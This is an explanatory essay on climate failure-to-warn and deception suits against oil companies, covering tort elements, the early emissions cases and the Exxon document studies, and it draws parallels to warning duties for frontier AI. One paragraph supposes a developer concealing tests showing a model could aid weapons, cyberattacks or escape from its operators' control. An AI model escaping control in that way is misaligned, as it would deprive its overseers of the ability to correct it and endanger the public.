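# Climate failure-to-warn suits against oil companies and what they show about warning duties for AI risk

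## What a failure-to-warn claim requires, and why a global harm strains it

Failure to warn is a claim in American tort law, the largely judge-made rules for suing someone who has caused harm. The plaintiff contends that a seller knew or should have known of a danger in its product, had a duty to warn of it, and caused an injury by not doing so. Such suits usually concern products like drugs or power tools, but since 2017 US states, cities and counties have brought them over climate change. They allege that oil companies knew for decades that burning their products would heat the planet, and kept quiet about it or misled the public. A federal government lawyer told the Supreme Court that 60 states and localities had filed nearly identical suits (Bomboy, 2026, *Climate change lawsuit to kick off Supreme Court’s next term*). None had reached trial by the autumn of 2026.

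Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, have written publicly about catastrophic risks from their products. If one of these catastrophes happened or seemed close, plaintiffs would probably model their suits on the climate cases, because those are the fullest attempt so far to sue over a failure to warn of a global harm.

### The elements of the claim

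In March 2026, Maryland's Supreme Court threw out three climate suits, partly because the judges refused to recognise a duty to warn the entire human race. In that ruling, *Mayor & City Council of Baltimore v. B.P. P.L.C.*, Justice Booth listed four things a plaintiff must show in a failure-to-warn claim: the defendant owed a duty to warn, the defendant breached that duty, the failure had a direct causal connection to the injury, and the plaintiff suffered harm. A duty is the legal obligation of care that one party owes another. A judge decides whether it exists, so a case can end at the first element before a jury hears evidence on the other three.

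A failure-to-warn claim can be brought in negligence or strict liability, and California's model jury instructions show the difference. For negligence, under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1222. Negligence* (2025), jurors must find that the seller knew or reasonably should have known both that the product was dangerous and that users would not realise it, and that a reasonable seller in the same position would have warned them. The strict-liability version, in the Judicial Council's *CACI No. 1205. Strict Liability* (2025), omits the reasonable-seller test. If accepted science at the time of sale made the risk knowable, ordinary consumers would not have recognised it, and the missing warning was a substantial factor in the harm, the company cannot defend itself by showing that a prudent competitor would not have warned users either.

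Even under strict liability, a seller is not liable for failing to warn of a danger that nobody could have known about. California courts, however, hold sellers to the knowledge of an expert in the field, whatever their own staff knew. Maryland's judges went further and said that the strict-liability and negligence versions of the claim had "morphed together". Both require a duty, as Judge Battaglia explained for the state's highest court in *Mary Gourdine v. Ellen Crews* (2008).

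Breach is seldom hard to prove once a seller has a duty to warn. Battaglia recalled an older Maryland case about cologne, where the court said that a warning costs little more than some extra printing on a label, so the balance of cost and danger nearly always favours giving one. Climate plaintiffs have more trouble with the rule that sellers need not warn of known or obvious dangers. President Lyndon Johnson's science advisers warned of global warming in 1965, so an oil company can argue that the public had already been warned. The plaintiffs answer that the industry then spent heavily to make people doubt that warning. AI developers could try the same defence, since much of their talk about risk has been public.

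### Foreseeable harm without a duty

The insulin case that Battaglia decided shows why duty causes so much trouble. One morning in February 2002, Ellen Crews, who had Type I diabetes, took two Eli Lilly insulin products and set off by car from Baltimore. According to the lawsuit, she blacked out at the wheel. Her car struck one driven by Isaac Gourdine, which left the highway and hit a tractor-trailer, killing him. Gourdine's widow sued Lilly, alleging that the company knew the combination raised the risk of low blood sugar between 6 a.m. and noon and left this off the label.

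The court ruled for Lilly even though a driver who passes out may foreseeably kill a stranger. Battaglia wrote that foreseeability is among the most important factors in finding a duty but does not create one by itself. The judge must also ask, as a matter of policy, whether the law should protect this plaintiff from this defendant, and Maryland courts look for a close or direct effect of the defendant's conduct on the plaintiff. A duty to warn for Gourdine's sake would have extended to everyone on the road. The trial judge had already objected to such an "amorphous" class of possible plaintiffs.

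Other courts define the duty to warn more broadly. Gourdine's widow cited decisions from Alabama, Hawaii and Washington that held doctors liable to bystanders for failing to warn patients about driving on their medication. Maryland had also adopted a general rule from the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American tort law, that covers people whom a supplier should expect its product to endanger as well as the people who use it. Read literally, that rule covers a great many people endangered by global warming. Whether a climate failure-to-warn suit can succeed in a state depends largely on how literally its judges read the rule.

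### Silence and deception

A company can also be liable for misleading people with false or misleading statements. This kind of claim, called a deception claim, can be brought under the common law (judge-made law) or a consumer-protection statute, and it does not depend on any general duty to speak.

Cigarette law shows the difference between a duty to warn and a duty not to deceive. Federal law requires a health warning on every packet, and Congress has barred the states from imposing further requirements "based on smoking and health" on cigarette advertising. A smoker therefore cannot sue on the ground that the advertisements should have carried more warnings. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Altria Group, Inc. v. Good* (2008), smokers from Maine instead alleged that Philip Morris had deceived them by selling "light" cigarettes with "lowered tar and nicotine". The yields were lower in a standard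 laboratory test, but the smokers alleged that the company knew people cover the ventilation holes, take bigger puffs and hold the smoke in for longer, and so inhale as much tar as they would from regular cigarettes. The justices let the suit continue by five votes to four, because the smokers relied on a general duty not to deceive, which applies to sellers of every kind.

Plaintiffs plead both failure to warn and deception because either claim alone would miss some companies. Only a duty to warn covers a company that stayed completely silent, since it never lied. Deception covers a company that had no duty to warn but misled people when it chose to speak. The tobacco cases show that pleading both also has a tactical benefit, because federal law may bar one claim but not the other.

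The climate complaints combine failure to warn with deception. Honolulu sued Sunoco, Exxon Mobil and others for both versions of failure to warn, trespass, public nuisance (interference with the public's rights) and private nuisance (interference with the use of land). None of these counts has deception in its name, but they all rest on the same theory. Chief Justice Recktenwald (2023), writing for Hawaii's Supreme Court in *City and County of Honolulu v. Sunoco LP*, described it as a claim that the companies knew of the danger, did not tell consumers, and ran a disinformation campaign to sell more fuel. Baltimore also sued under Maryland's consumer-protection statute, but it did not appeal when the trial judge dismissed that count.

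### Causation

Actual cause is the factual question of whether the harm would have happened anyway. In a warning case, this means asking what would have happened if the seller had still sold the product but had warned about its dangers. California courts hold that a seller is not liable if the injury would have occurred even with an adequate warning.

The substantial-factor test helps when a harm has several causes and removing any one of them might change nothing. Jurors ask whether the defendant's conduct contributed more than trivially to the harm. Honolulu and Baltimore both use the phrase "substantial factor" to describe the oil companies' part in global warming.

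Proximate cause is a limit judges place on liability even when the factual connection is clear. The consequences of any act continue without end, so courts have to stop counting them at some point. According to a textbook passage that Booth and Battaglia both quote, that point comes from "our more or less inadequately expressed ideas of what justice demands".

### Standing, preemption and the motion to dismiss

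Before a jury hears arguments about cause, a plaintiff must meet several requirements. One is standing, which requires an injury that is traceable to the defendant and that a court can remedy. A city with a flooded road plainly has an injury, but tracing it to Exxon Mobil is harder. Federal courts apply the standing requirement more strictly than many state courts do, and *Applying Attribution* (Kysar and Soparkar, 2023), a teaching module for judges, gives this as one reason oil companies have tried so persistently to move the climate suits into federal court.

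Preemption is the rule, based on the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, that federal law overrides conflicting state law. Congress can state the override in a statute, as it did for cigarette advertising. Judges can also infer it where federal law is so thorough that it leaves the states no room, or where a state rule conflicts with a federal one. In *Altria*, the justices started by assuming that Congress had not displaced the states' traditional powers unless it clearly meant to. The Clean Air Act has no clause about marketing fuel, so the oil companies have to argue that preemption is implied. They rely on the Act and on federal common law, which is made by judges and governs a few subjects, such as pollution that crosses state lines. The main question in *Suncor v. Boulder County*, the Colorado case listed first on the Supreme Court's October 2026 calendar, is whether federal law bars the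 climate claims.

Many of the important climate rulings answer a motion to dismiss, which is a request to end a case at the start because it fails in law even if every alleged fact is true. The Honolulu trial judge would grant one only if it appeared beyond doubt that the plaintiffs could prove no set of facts entitling them to relief. Denying the motion lets the plaintiffs continue, and granting it means the companies have won on the law, but neither ruling decides whether the companies concealed anything or were honest. A ruling for the plaintiffs can also leave legal questions open. Boulder's lawyers told the justices that Colorado's highest court, which had ruled for them on preemption, had not yet decided whether they had a valid claim under Colorado law, as Bomboy reports.

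### What makes a risk diffuse

Judges built tort law around disputes in which A "wrongfully, directly, and exclusively injures B" (Kysar 2011, *What climate change can do about tort law*). A diffuse risk instead comes from many actors whose contributions are hard to tell apart, and it affects very large numbers of people, often much later. Each of these features makes it harder for a plaintiff to prove some element of the claim.

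Emissions come from so many sources that a single company can contest actual cause by arguing that the seas would have risen without it. Those emissions also mix, which makes damages hard to apportion. The Maryland governments conceded this in their pleadings, noting that a molecule of carbon dioxide carries no marker of its origin. Universal exposure makes a duty to warn harder to establish, since a duty owed to everyone on earth looks to some judges like no duty at all. It also weakens claims such as private nuisance in Maryland, where plaintiffs must show an injury different in kind from the public's.

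Delay may be the least discussed of these features. Most of the drivers who might have heeded a warning in 1970 will not be among the taxpayers who pay for a sea wall. Lord Sales (2025), a judge of the UK Supreme Court, observed in a speech that tort law, on the conventional view, deals with events that have already occurred, while legislation can more readily address future ones. Tort law therefore fits slow harms poorly, because plaintiffs who sue early have little loss to show and those who wait may sue too late to prevent the damage.

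Kysar concluded in 2011 that climate plaintiffs were unlikely to win on the merits. Peter (2012), in *A Comment on "What Climate Change Can Do About Tort Law*," summarised Kysar as predicting that plaintiffs would have difficulty with every element and that courts would have to stretch or overcome precedent each time. Kysar did not think judges should therefore refuse to hear the cases. In 2023 Kysar and Soparkar argued that tort law already has the tools to manage them, including the rule that someone suing over a public nuisance must show a harm distinct from everyone else's.

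### The causal chain

The climate plaintiffs' story has five links. All of them are allegations.

1. The companies concealed what they knew. Industry leaders understood by 1965 that their products were warming the planet, and from about 1990 the companies paid to cast doubt on the science.
2. The world burned more oil and gas than it would have if buyers and governments had known the truth.
3. The extra fuel put extra greenhouse gas into the air and made the warming worse.
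4. The warming did local damage. In Honolulu, flooding and sea level rise have already harmed beach parks, roads and drains.
5. The public paid, through repairs, planning for worse to come, the health costs of heat, and lost tax revenue from tourism.

The science behind the third link is strong in general terms. The second link looks like the weakest, because the plaintiffs cannot simply point to all the warming that fossil fuels have caused. Under their own theory, only the warming that would have been avoided if the companies had been candid counts, and nobody can observe how much that is. The companies answer that emissions come from "billions of daily choices, over more than a century", made by governments, businesses and individuals. People also kept buying petrol long after global warming was common knowledge, which helps the companies' case. The plaintiffs can reply that by then the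 roads and cars had already been built and the doubts had already taken hold.

A comparable chain for frontier AI might begin with a developer whose own tests show that a model can help someone make a biological weapon, break into critical computer systems, or escape its operators' control. The developer omits the result from what it publishes, or plays it down. Businesses and governments then adopt such systems faster, and regulate them less, than they otherwise would. Capable models from several companies spread through the world's software and infrastructure, a disaster follows, and the public suffers the harm. This chain concerns mass-casualty weapons, large-scale cyberattacks and loss of human control over AI systems; a chatbot's injury to a single user is closer to an ordinary product case. The three risks also differ in how diffuse they are. If one company's model helped someone start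 an epidemic, the company's logs might provide proof, and the suit would resemble *Gourdine*, with a known seller, a known user and many deaths among third parties. A gradual loss of control across many companies' systems would look much more like climate change. It would be harder to sue over in one respect, since Honolulu can already show flooded roads, while an award of damages might be worth little after the worst AI outcomes.

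## 2004 to 2012: the first climate suits attack emissions and fail

The plaintiffs in the first climate suits focused more on emissions from smokestacks and exhaust pipes than on warnings. They argued that greenhouse gases are pollution, and that the biggest polluters should either cut their emissions or pay for the damage.

In July 2004, eight states, New York City and three land trusts sued four private power companies and the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned utility (later *American Electric Power v. Connecticut*). In 2005, Mississippi residents sued oil, coal and chemical companies over property damage from Hurricane Katrina (*Comer v. Murphy Oil USA*). California sued six carmakers in 2006 (*California v. General Motors*), and the Alaskan village of Kivalina sued ExxonMobil and other energy companies in 2008 (*Native Village of Kivalina v. ExxonMobil*). None of these suits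 reached trial or won the plaintiffs anything.

### Why emissions, and why federal court

States had used public nuisance against out-of-state polluters for a century. In 1907 Georgia persuaded the Supreme Court to act against Tennessee copper smelters whose fumes were killing its forests and crops. In 1972, in a dispute over Milwaukee's sewage in Lake Michigan, the justices held that federal common law governed such cases. Anyone suing over gases that cross every state line would naturally start there, and a claim under federal common law belongs in federal court. (The Mississippi plaintiffs were an exception. They relied on state law and got into federal court because they and the companies came from different states.)

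In 2003 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) decided that it lacked authority to regulate greenhouse gases to address climate change. The states suing the power companies wanted a judge to cap each company's carbon dioxide emissions instead, and to lower the cap every year for at least a decade. According to their complaint, the five defendants were the largest emitters in the country. Together they released 650 million tons of carbon dioxide a year, a quarter of the American power sector's emissions but only 2.5 percent of human emissions worldwide.

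All four trial judges dismissed the suits as raising a "political question", an issue that the Constitution leaves to Congress and the president. In the California case against carmakers, Judge Martin Jenkins thought the suit would have forced him to balance reducing global warming against economic development, according to ABA Journal's *Car Public Nuisance Suit Tossed*. The carmakers' products were legal, and he had no standard for deciding how much carbon dioxide was too much.

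In the Mississippi case, Judge Louis Guirola reasoned more bluntly that "all of us are responsible" for the emissions, so the injuries were attributable to a larger group than the companies in court. Mondaq's *Federal Courts Dismiss Tort Claims Against Industry for Alleged Global Climate Change* quotes the remark.

California appealed, then dropped its case in 2009. In its notice of withdrawal, the state cited progress under the Obama administration on fuel economy and on an EPA finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *California v. General Motors Corp*.

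### Massachusetts v. EPA

The EPA could make that finding because of *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), in which a group of states and others challenged the agency's refusal to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. The Supreme Court ruled for them 5–4. Justice Stevens held that greenhouse gases fit the Clean Air Act's broad definition of an air pollutant, so the EPA could regulate them and could not refuse for reasons unconnected to the statute.

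Stevens first had to find that at least one petitioner had standing, and he relied on Massachusetts. The state owned coastal land that the rising sea was already covering. American vehicles produced about 6 percent of the world's carbon dioxide emissions, which he considered a meaningful contribution even though regulating new cars would not stop global warming by itself. Stevens also wrote that states "are not normal litigants" in federal court and that Massachusetts deserved "special solicitude". States gave up some of their sovereign powers when they joined the union, including the power to negotiate emissions treaties, and Congress had given them a right to challenge the EPA's decisions.

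The ruling gave climate plaintiffs an argument for standing, but in that case a state, Massachusetts, was suing a regulator under a statute. Nobody yet knew whether the reasoning would help a village suing Exxon.

### Tracing the damage to a defendant

Traceability, the link between the injury and the defendant's conduct, is the hardest part of standing to show when a risk is diffuse. In the autumn of 2009, three federal courts ruled on it within four weeks and disagreed.

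The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, ruled first, on September 21. It revived the power-company suit and found that the states, the city and the land trusts all had standing. The injuries included a shrinking mountain snowpack in California, which the state depends on for water, and future losses such as flooded coasts. On traceability, the companies objected that they produced only a small share of world emissions. The judges answered that standing does not require the proof of causation that a plaintiff needs to win at trial. At this early stage, the plaintiffs only had to allege that the companies' emissions *contributed* to the injury, and the court could consider how much later. Relying on *Massachusetts*, the judges also found that a court order could provide a remedy by slowing the damage, even if it could not end it.

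Nine days later, in California, Judge Saundra Brown Armstrong rejected nearly the same argument in *Kivalina*. About 400 people, nearly all of them Alaska Natives, lived in the village of Kivalina, on a thin strip of land north of the Arctic Circle. Sea ice used to shield the village from autumn and winter storms, but the ice was forming later and melting earlier, and waves were eroding the shore. Moving the village would cost between $95 million and $400 million.

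Armstrong's reasoning on traceability went roughly as follows.

1. The village's lawyers took their "contribution" test from cases under the Clean Water Act, where a plaintiff need not show whose waste did the damage. In those cases the defendant had discharged more than its permit allowed. Congress had set a limit, so judges could presume that breaking it contributed to the harm.
2. No federal limit on greenhouse gases existed, so there was nothing to base a presumption on.
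3. Without it, the village had to connect its erosion to these particular companies. By its own account, countless emitters had caused global warming over centuries, and their gases had mixed in the atmosphere. Armstrong saw "no realistic possibility of tracing any particular alleged effect" to any particular emitter.
4. Distance made matters worse. The water cases involved people close to the discharge, whereas the village's theory would let people anywhere in the world sue any emitter.
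5. *Massachusetts* did not help, because the village was not using a right that Congress had created to challenge a regulator.

The first two steps are the easiest to criticize because they make a polluter harder to sue when the government has set no limits, which is when a victim most needs a court. The third is harder to rebut. Attribution research can now estimate one company's share of the warming from everyone's combined emissions, but it doesn't trace the path Armstrong wanted from particular emissions to a particular harm.

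The third ruling came on October 16 from a panel of the Fifth Circuit, which covers Mississippi. In *Comer v. Murphy Oil USA* (Dennis, 2009), the property owners argued that greenhouse gases from the companies' American operations had helped warm the planet, and that this warming had raised the sea and made Katrina stronger. The panel let the nuisance, trespass and negligence claims continue, noting that the Supreme Court had accepted much the same chain of causes in *Massachusetts*. One judge would still have dismissed the case for lack of proximate cause.

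The Fifth Circuit's *Comer v. Murphy Oil USA* (2013) recounts how the property owners then lost their victory. Seven of the court's 16 active judges had recused themselves, apparently in many cases because of financial ties to the defendants, according to Legal Planet's *Comer craziness* (2010). Six of the other nine voted to rehear the case as a full court, which under the court's rules erased the panel's decision. Then another judge stepped aside, leaving too few to hear the case. Five of the remaining eight dismissed the appeal, so Guirola's original dismissal stood. The plaintiffs sued again in 2011, this time naming 84 companies, but lost because a final judgment binds the parties even if it was wrong and nobody properly reviewed it. The Fifth Circuit has since changed its rule so that if the full court loses its quorum, the panel's decision is reinstated, though not as precedent.

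The Supreme Court split four to four on standing in the power-company case, so it did not decide whether a state can trace climate damage to a private company. Justice Sotomayor did not take part because she had sat on the Second Circuit panel before her promotion. Four justices thought that "at least some plaintiffs" had standing under *Massachusetts*. The other four thought that none did, either because they still agreed with the *Massachusetts* dissent or because they considered that case different. A tie leaves the lower court's ruling in place for the parties but sets no precedent. The split gave even less guidance to villages, cities and homeowners, since the four votes for standing may have depended on the special treatment of states.

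### How the Clean Air Act displaced the claim

The tie allowed the justices to reach the power companies' other arguments, and on June 20, 2011 all eight ruled against the states. Federal judges make common law only where Congress has left a gap, and they lose that power once a statute "speaks directly" to the question, a rule called displacement. Justice Ginsburg reasoned that *Massachusetts* had already made carbon dioxide a pollutant under the Clean Air Act. Under the Act, the EPA was to decide whether and how to limit power plants' emissions of it, and states could petition the agency and challenge its decisions in court. She concluded that federal judges therefore could not set their own limits.

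The states replied that federal common law still applied because the EPA had not yet set any limits for existing power plants. Ginsburg answered that Congress had displaced the common law by giving the EPA the decision whether to regulate, so the claim would be barred even if the agency ultimately chose not to. She added that judges are poorly equipped to set emissions limits because they cannot commission studies or invite public comment and must rely on the parties' evidence.

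Several of the states had fought to establish that the Clean Air Act covers greenhouse gases. They won that point in 2007, and they lost the nuisance suit in 2011 because of it.

On appeal, Kivalina's lawyers argued that their case differed from the one against the power companies. The plaintiffs in that case had wanted a court to limit future emissions, which is the EPA's job, while the village wanted money for damage already done, which the Clean Air Act does not provide. In September 2012 the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, ruled against the village. Judge Sidney Thomas held that when a statute displaces a common-law claim, it displaces every remedy under that claim. He wrote that help for the village would have to come from the legislative and executive branches.

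This seems harsh, because the Act took away the village's federal claim and gave it nothing in exchange. There is still a case for the rule, because a judge who awards damages for emissions must first decide that they were unreasonable, and Congress had given that kind of decision to the EPA. Judge Philip Pro agreed with the result but found the Supreme Court's precedents on damages hard to reconcile. He would also have dismissed the case for lack of standing, for reasons much like Armstrong's. The Supreme Court declined without comment to hear the village's appeal in May 2013 (University of Victoria, *Kivalina v. ExxonMobil Corp*, 2023).

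### The question left open about state law

The states had also pleaded state nuisance law as a fallback. Ginsburg did not decide whether that claim could survive, because nobody had briefed it. She did note that Congress can displace federal common law simply by addressing the subject, but can preempt state law only with the clear purpose that the justices had looked for in *Altria*. *High Court Limits GHG Nuisance Claims In AEP Ruling* (Bricketto, 2011) reported on the day of the ruling that experts considered the opinion narrow and expected climate nuisance claims to continue.

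Ginsburg pointed to *International Paper Co. v. Ouellette* (1987). International Paper's mill on the New York side of Lake Champlain piped waste into the lake, and landowners on the Vermont side sued under Vermont nuisance law. The Supreme Court held that the Clean Water Act preempted their claim, because a mill with a valid New York permit would otherwise have to satisfy the vague nuisance standards of every state its waste might reach. The landowners could still sue under the law of New York, where the pollution started. That added only one state's rules, and New York could consider its own mill's interests when it wrote them.

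*Ouellette* works well for one mill polluting one lake, but it is much less clear what it allows when the pollution starts in every state and most foreign countries. A coastal city could perhaps sue an Ohio power plant under Ohio law, but to recover for global warming as a whole it would need the law of every place the emissions came from. *Ouellette* also concerned the Clean Water Act, and in 2011 the Supreme Court had not said whether the Clean Air Act permits the same kind of state-law suit.

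### The claims about misleading the public

Two of the four suits accused companies of deception. Kivalina's complaint alleged that some of the defendants, including ExxonMobil, had conspired to mislead the public about the science of global warming, partly by paying front groups to cast doubt on it. No judge ruled on whether this was true or whether it would have been unlawful. The village had pleaded it as a conspiracy to further the nuisance. Armstrong dismissed the state-law claims, including conspiracy, after the federal claim failed, and left the village free to bring them in state court. On appeal, Thomas rejected the conspiracy claim in one sentence because it depended on the nuisance claim, which had failed.

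The Mississippi plaintiffs also brought separate claims for fraudulent misrepresentation and civil conspiracy, which fared worse than their emissions claims in the Fifth Circuit in 2009. The same panel that found standing for the emissions claims threw these out as a generalised grievance, meaning a complaint that the plaintiffs shared with the whole American public and should take to their elected representatives.

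### What later plaintiffs changed

The clearest lesson was to stay out of federal court. State judges are not bound by the federal standing rules that defeated Kivalina, and state courts were the natural place to test the question Ginsburg had left open. The next governments to sue mostly filed in state court and pleaded only state law. They asked mainly for money, so that no judge would have to set an emissions cap.

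The plaintiffs also changed their accusation, from producing emissions to selling fuel while hiding its dangers. The Clean Air Act gives the EPA control over smokestack emissions but does not regulate what oil companies say about their products, so the new claim had a better chance of avoiding both displacement and preemption. The Second Circuit nevertheless later treated a suit over fuel sales as an emissions case, in *City of New York v. Chevron* (2021). The new approach made deception central to the case, and the plaintiffs needed much better evidence of what the companies had known.

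## 2015 to 2023: company documents turn the case from emissions to deception

Much of that evidence came out in September 2015, when the nonprofit site InsideClimate News began a nine-part series on Exxon's climate research. For the series, *Exxon The Road Not Taken*, Banerjee, Song and colleagues (2015) had spent eight months interviewing former employees and reading internal papers that dated back to the late 1970s. The Los Angeles Times published its own investigation in October. New York's attorney general soon subpoenaed the company, and by October 2016 the Commonwealth of Massachusetts (2016) had filed both sets of articles in court as exhibits.

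### What the companies' scientists predicted

In July 1977 James Black, a senior Exxon scientist, told the company's top executives that burning fossil fuels was the most likely way for people to change the global climate. A year later he wrote that there might be only five to ten years before hard decisions about energy became critical, according to the first article in the series (The Pulitzer Prizes, *Finalist* page). Exxon responded by fitting out a supertanker to measure how fast the oceans absorb carbon dioxide and hiring climate modellers. Henry Shaw, who led the early work, wanted a team that could "carry bad news, if any, to the corporation".

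Reporters and researchers later found similar papers from other companies and from the American Petroleum Institute (API), the industry's main trade association. These are some of the main forecasts.

| Year | Author | Forecast | Came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1968 | Elmer Robinson and R. C. Robbins, Stanford Research Institute, for the API | Significant temperature changes almost certain by 2000 | 2016 |
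| 1977–78 | James Black, Exxon | 2 to 3°C of warming if carbon dioxide doubles, and up to 10°C at the poles | 2015 |
| 1979 | Exxon staff | "Dramatic environmental effects" before 2050 if fuel use keeps to its trend | 2015 |
| 1980 | John Laurmann, speaking to an API task force | 2.5°C by 2038, with major economic consequences; 5°C by 2067, with catastrophic ones | 2015 |
| 1982 | M. B. Glaser, Exxon | 1.3 to 3.1°C from a doubling, probably not detectable before 1995 | 2015 |
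| 1982 | Roger Cohen, Exxon | 3°C from a doubling, plus or minus 1.5°C | 2015 |
| 1983 | Mobil staff | 1.7 to 3.3°C from a doubling; seas could rise 15 to 20 feet if polar ice melts | 2020 |
| 1988 | Shell staff | By the time warming is detectable, it may be too late for effective countermeasures | 2018 |

Glaser also wrote that nobody yet had unambiguous evidence of warming, and that big changes in energy use would be premature because they might harm the world's economies. Cohen told colleagues in 1982 that Exxon had an "ethical responsibility" to allow publication of its research, and the company's researchers published at least three papers over the next two years.

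Exxon's public message changed at the end of the 1980s. In June 1988 the NASA scientist James Hansen told the Senate that global warming had begun, and senators started discussing how to stop it. *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)* (Supran and Oreskes, 2017) describes a public relations plan from those months in which Exxon staff proposed to "emphasize the uncertainty" in the science. Exxon also helped found the Global Climate Coalition, a group of large companies that fought limits on emissions. Privately, the coalition's own experts rejected the sceptics' arguments in a 1995 primer that Mobil co-wrote. In 1998 a team convened by the API drafted a communications plan that defined victory as average citizens recognising the uncertainties in climate science.

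### Comparing the private and public statements

Internal forecasts are evidence of deception only if the companies told the public something different. Geoffrey Supran and Naomi Oreskes, both then at Harvard, compared 187 documents from Exxon, Mobil and ExxonMobil, which the first two formed by merging in 1999. The collection had 32 internal papers, 72 peer-reviewed publications, 47 other publications such as speeches and pamphlets, and 36 "advertorials", paid opinion pieces that ran in the New York Times between 1989 and 2004.

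One of the two authors coded every document for whether it acknowledged or doubted that global warming is real, human-caused and serious. They also recorded doubts that anyone could fix it at an acceptable cost. Both authors independently coded a sample of 36 documents and agreed at least 89 percent of the time. Because early doubts were often reasonable, they excused doubt about whether the planet was warming in anything published up to 1990, and doubt about human causes up to 1995. By their account, the UN's climate science panel reached the first conclusion in 1990 and the second in 1995.

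Among the documents that took a position on whether warming is real and caused by people, 83 percent of the peer-reviewed papers and 80 percent of the internal documents acknowledged that it is. Only 12 percent of the advertorials did, and 81 percent expressed doubt. Doubt that the problem has a workable solution appeared in 64 percent of the advertorials and 3 percent of the peer-reviewed papers.

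The figure for internal papers depends heavily on the allowance for early doubt, because nearly all of those papers predate 1990. Without the allowance, 61 percent of the papers that take a position mix acknowledgment with doubt, and only 17 percent acknowledge without reservation. The papers read like a scientific discussion with both sides in it rather than a secret confession. The advertorials, published later when the science was firmer, mostly repeated the doubts.

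A jury might care more about one bad advertisement than about percentages. In 2000 ExxonMobil ran an advertorial called "Unsettled Science" with a graph based on oceanographer Lloyd Keigwin's reconstruction of temperatures in the Sargasso Sea, part of the Atlantic. Keigwin called the company's use of his data "very misleading" because they could not represent the whole planet. A 1996 advertorial included the claim that cooling from soot and other particles offset the warming from greenhouse gases, an argument that Exxon's own scientists had found unconvincing in 1985.

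### ExxonMobil's reply

ExxonMobil called the study "inaccurate and preposterous" and the work of activists. It also said the authors had admitted they were wrong to accuse the company of hiding its research. Oreskes and Supran replied in *Yes, ExxonMobil misled the public* (2017) that they had never made that accusation. In their study, they had credited Exxon with contributing to climate science.

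Vijay Swarup, the company's vice president for research and development, published a more careful critique in 2020. According to InsideClimate News' *Exxon Turns to Academia to Try to Discredit Harvard Research*, Swarup complained that the Harvard study relied on a tiny share of Mobil's advertorials, "cherry-picked" by Greenpeace. He also argued that the study created a false inconsistency by comparing Mobil's advertisements with Exxon's internal papers, and he cited a company-commissioned review that questioned the coding method.

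The complaint about the sample turned out to matter little. In a 2020 addendum, Supran and Oreskes searched newspaper archives and reviewed 1,448 advertisements, most of them unrelated to climate. Of the 39 from 1989 to 2004 that took a position on whether people were warming the planet, 28 expressed doubt, or 72 percent compared with the earlier figure of 81 percent. When they added earlier and later years, the share fell to about half. After 2004, the company wrote mostly about addressing the "risks" of climate change, without explicitly saying that people caused it.

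Swarup's point about the two companies matters more in court, where a plaintiff who alleges that a company knowingly misled people must show what that company knew. *Reply to Comment on ‘Assessing ExxonMobil’s climate change communications (1977–2014)’* (Supran and Oreskes, 2020) presents the 1983 Mobil report listed above. By itself, the report is weak evidence of what Mobil believed in the late 1990s, because its writers noted "considerable scientific uncertainty". The 1995 primer is much better evidence. Mobil helped write it, and two years later told newspaper readers that "we still don't know what role man-made greenhouse gases might play".

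Both sides have conflicts of interest. The Rockefeller Family Fund helped pay for the 2017 study, and Supran and Oreskes have given expert input to some of the lawsuits. ExxonMobil paid its reviewer to help defend it against such suits, and Swarup's article did not disclose the payment. Outsiders can still check the study's coding, because Supran and Oreskes published the quotations behind it.

### Scoring the forecasts

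*Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, by Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (January 2023), tested 16 temperature projections from company documents against the temperatures that followed, in most cases up to 2019. The projections appeared in seven internal memos and five peer-reviewed papers written between 1977 and 2003. Company scientists had built or run the models behind 12 of them, usually with academic partners, and had taken the other four from outside research.

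They used two tests. The simpler one compares predicted and observed warming per decade. A good model can fail it, however, if the forecaster guessed wrongly how much carbon dioxide people would emit. The other test corrects for this by relating warming to radiative forcing, the extra energy that greenhouse gases trap:

*Warming per doubling of carbon dioxide = 3.7 × (change in temperature ÷ change in forcing)*

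Doubling the carbon dioxide concentration produces a forcing of 3.7 watts per square metre. Where a document gave only carbon dioxide concentrations, the paper estimated the change in forcing as 5.35 times the natural logarithm of the later concentration divided by the earlier one.

A projection passed if the 95 percent confidence interval for the gap between forecast and observation included zero. Ten of the 16 projections passed the simpler test and 12 passed the other. When each graph or table is counted once, instead of each scenario, 10 of 12 passed the simpler test and 9 of 12 passed the other. The reported accuracy is therefore 63 to 83 percent across both tests and both ways of counting. The company's scientists projected an average of 0.20°C of warming per decade, compared with an average of 0.19°C across 18 academic and government projections.

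The researchers also gave each projection a skill score, on which 100 percent is a perfect forecast and zero is no better than predicting no change. The company's projections averaged 67 percent on the simpler test. Hansen's 1988 projections for Congress scored between 38 and 66 percent. The company's best projection, from a 1985 chapter by Martin Hoffert and Exxon's Brian Flannery, scored 99 percent. Black's 1977 projection overestimated the warming and did worse than a forecast of no warming.

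These scores are of limited use to a plaintiff because a forecast that proved right by 2019 does not show that managers believed it in 1982, when they had good reason to be unsure. The margins of error are better evidence. The scientists' projections carried an uncertainty of about 21 percent, compared with 16 percent for independent academics, and none suggested that human-caused warming would not occur. In ten internal reports and one paper from 1979 to 1985, company scientists also estimated when that warming would become detectable, with a median of about 2000. In 2004 ExxonMobil was still telling the public that scientific uncertainties limited its ability to determine the human role in recent climate change.

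### How the complaints use the documents

In July 2017, the California counties of San Mateo and Marin and the city of Imperial Beach sued more than 30 fossil-fuel companies in state court. Baltimore sued 26 companies a year later. The complaints include failure-to-warn claims and cite the industry's documents to show that the companies knew of the danger.

The Mayor and City Council of Baltimore's *Appellant's Opening Brief* alleges that the companies had been researching global warming since at least the 1960s and foresaw catastrophic effects. According to the city, they should have warned consumers and the public, but instead attacked sound evidence and promoted theories they knew to be false, both directly and through paid surrogates. The brief also alleges that the companies spent money to protect their own infrastructure from the changing climate. If the city can prove this, it could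 be stronger evidence than any memo, because a company that builds for higher seas would find it hard to claim that it doubted the seas would rise.

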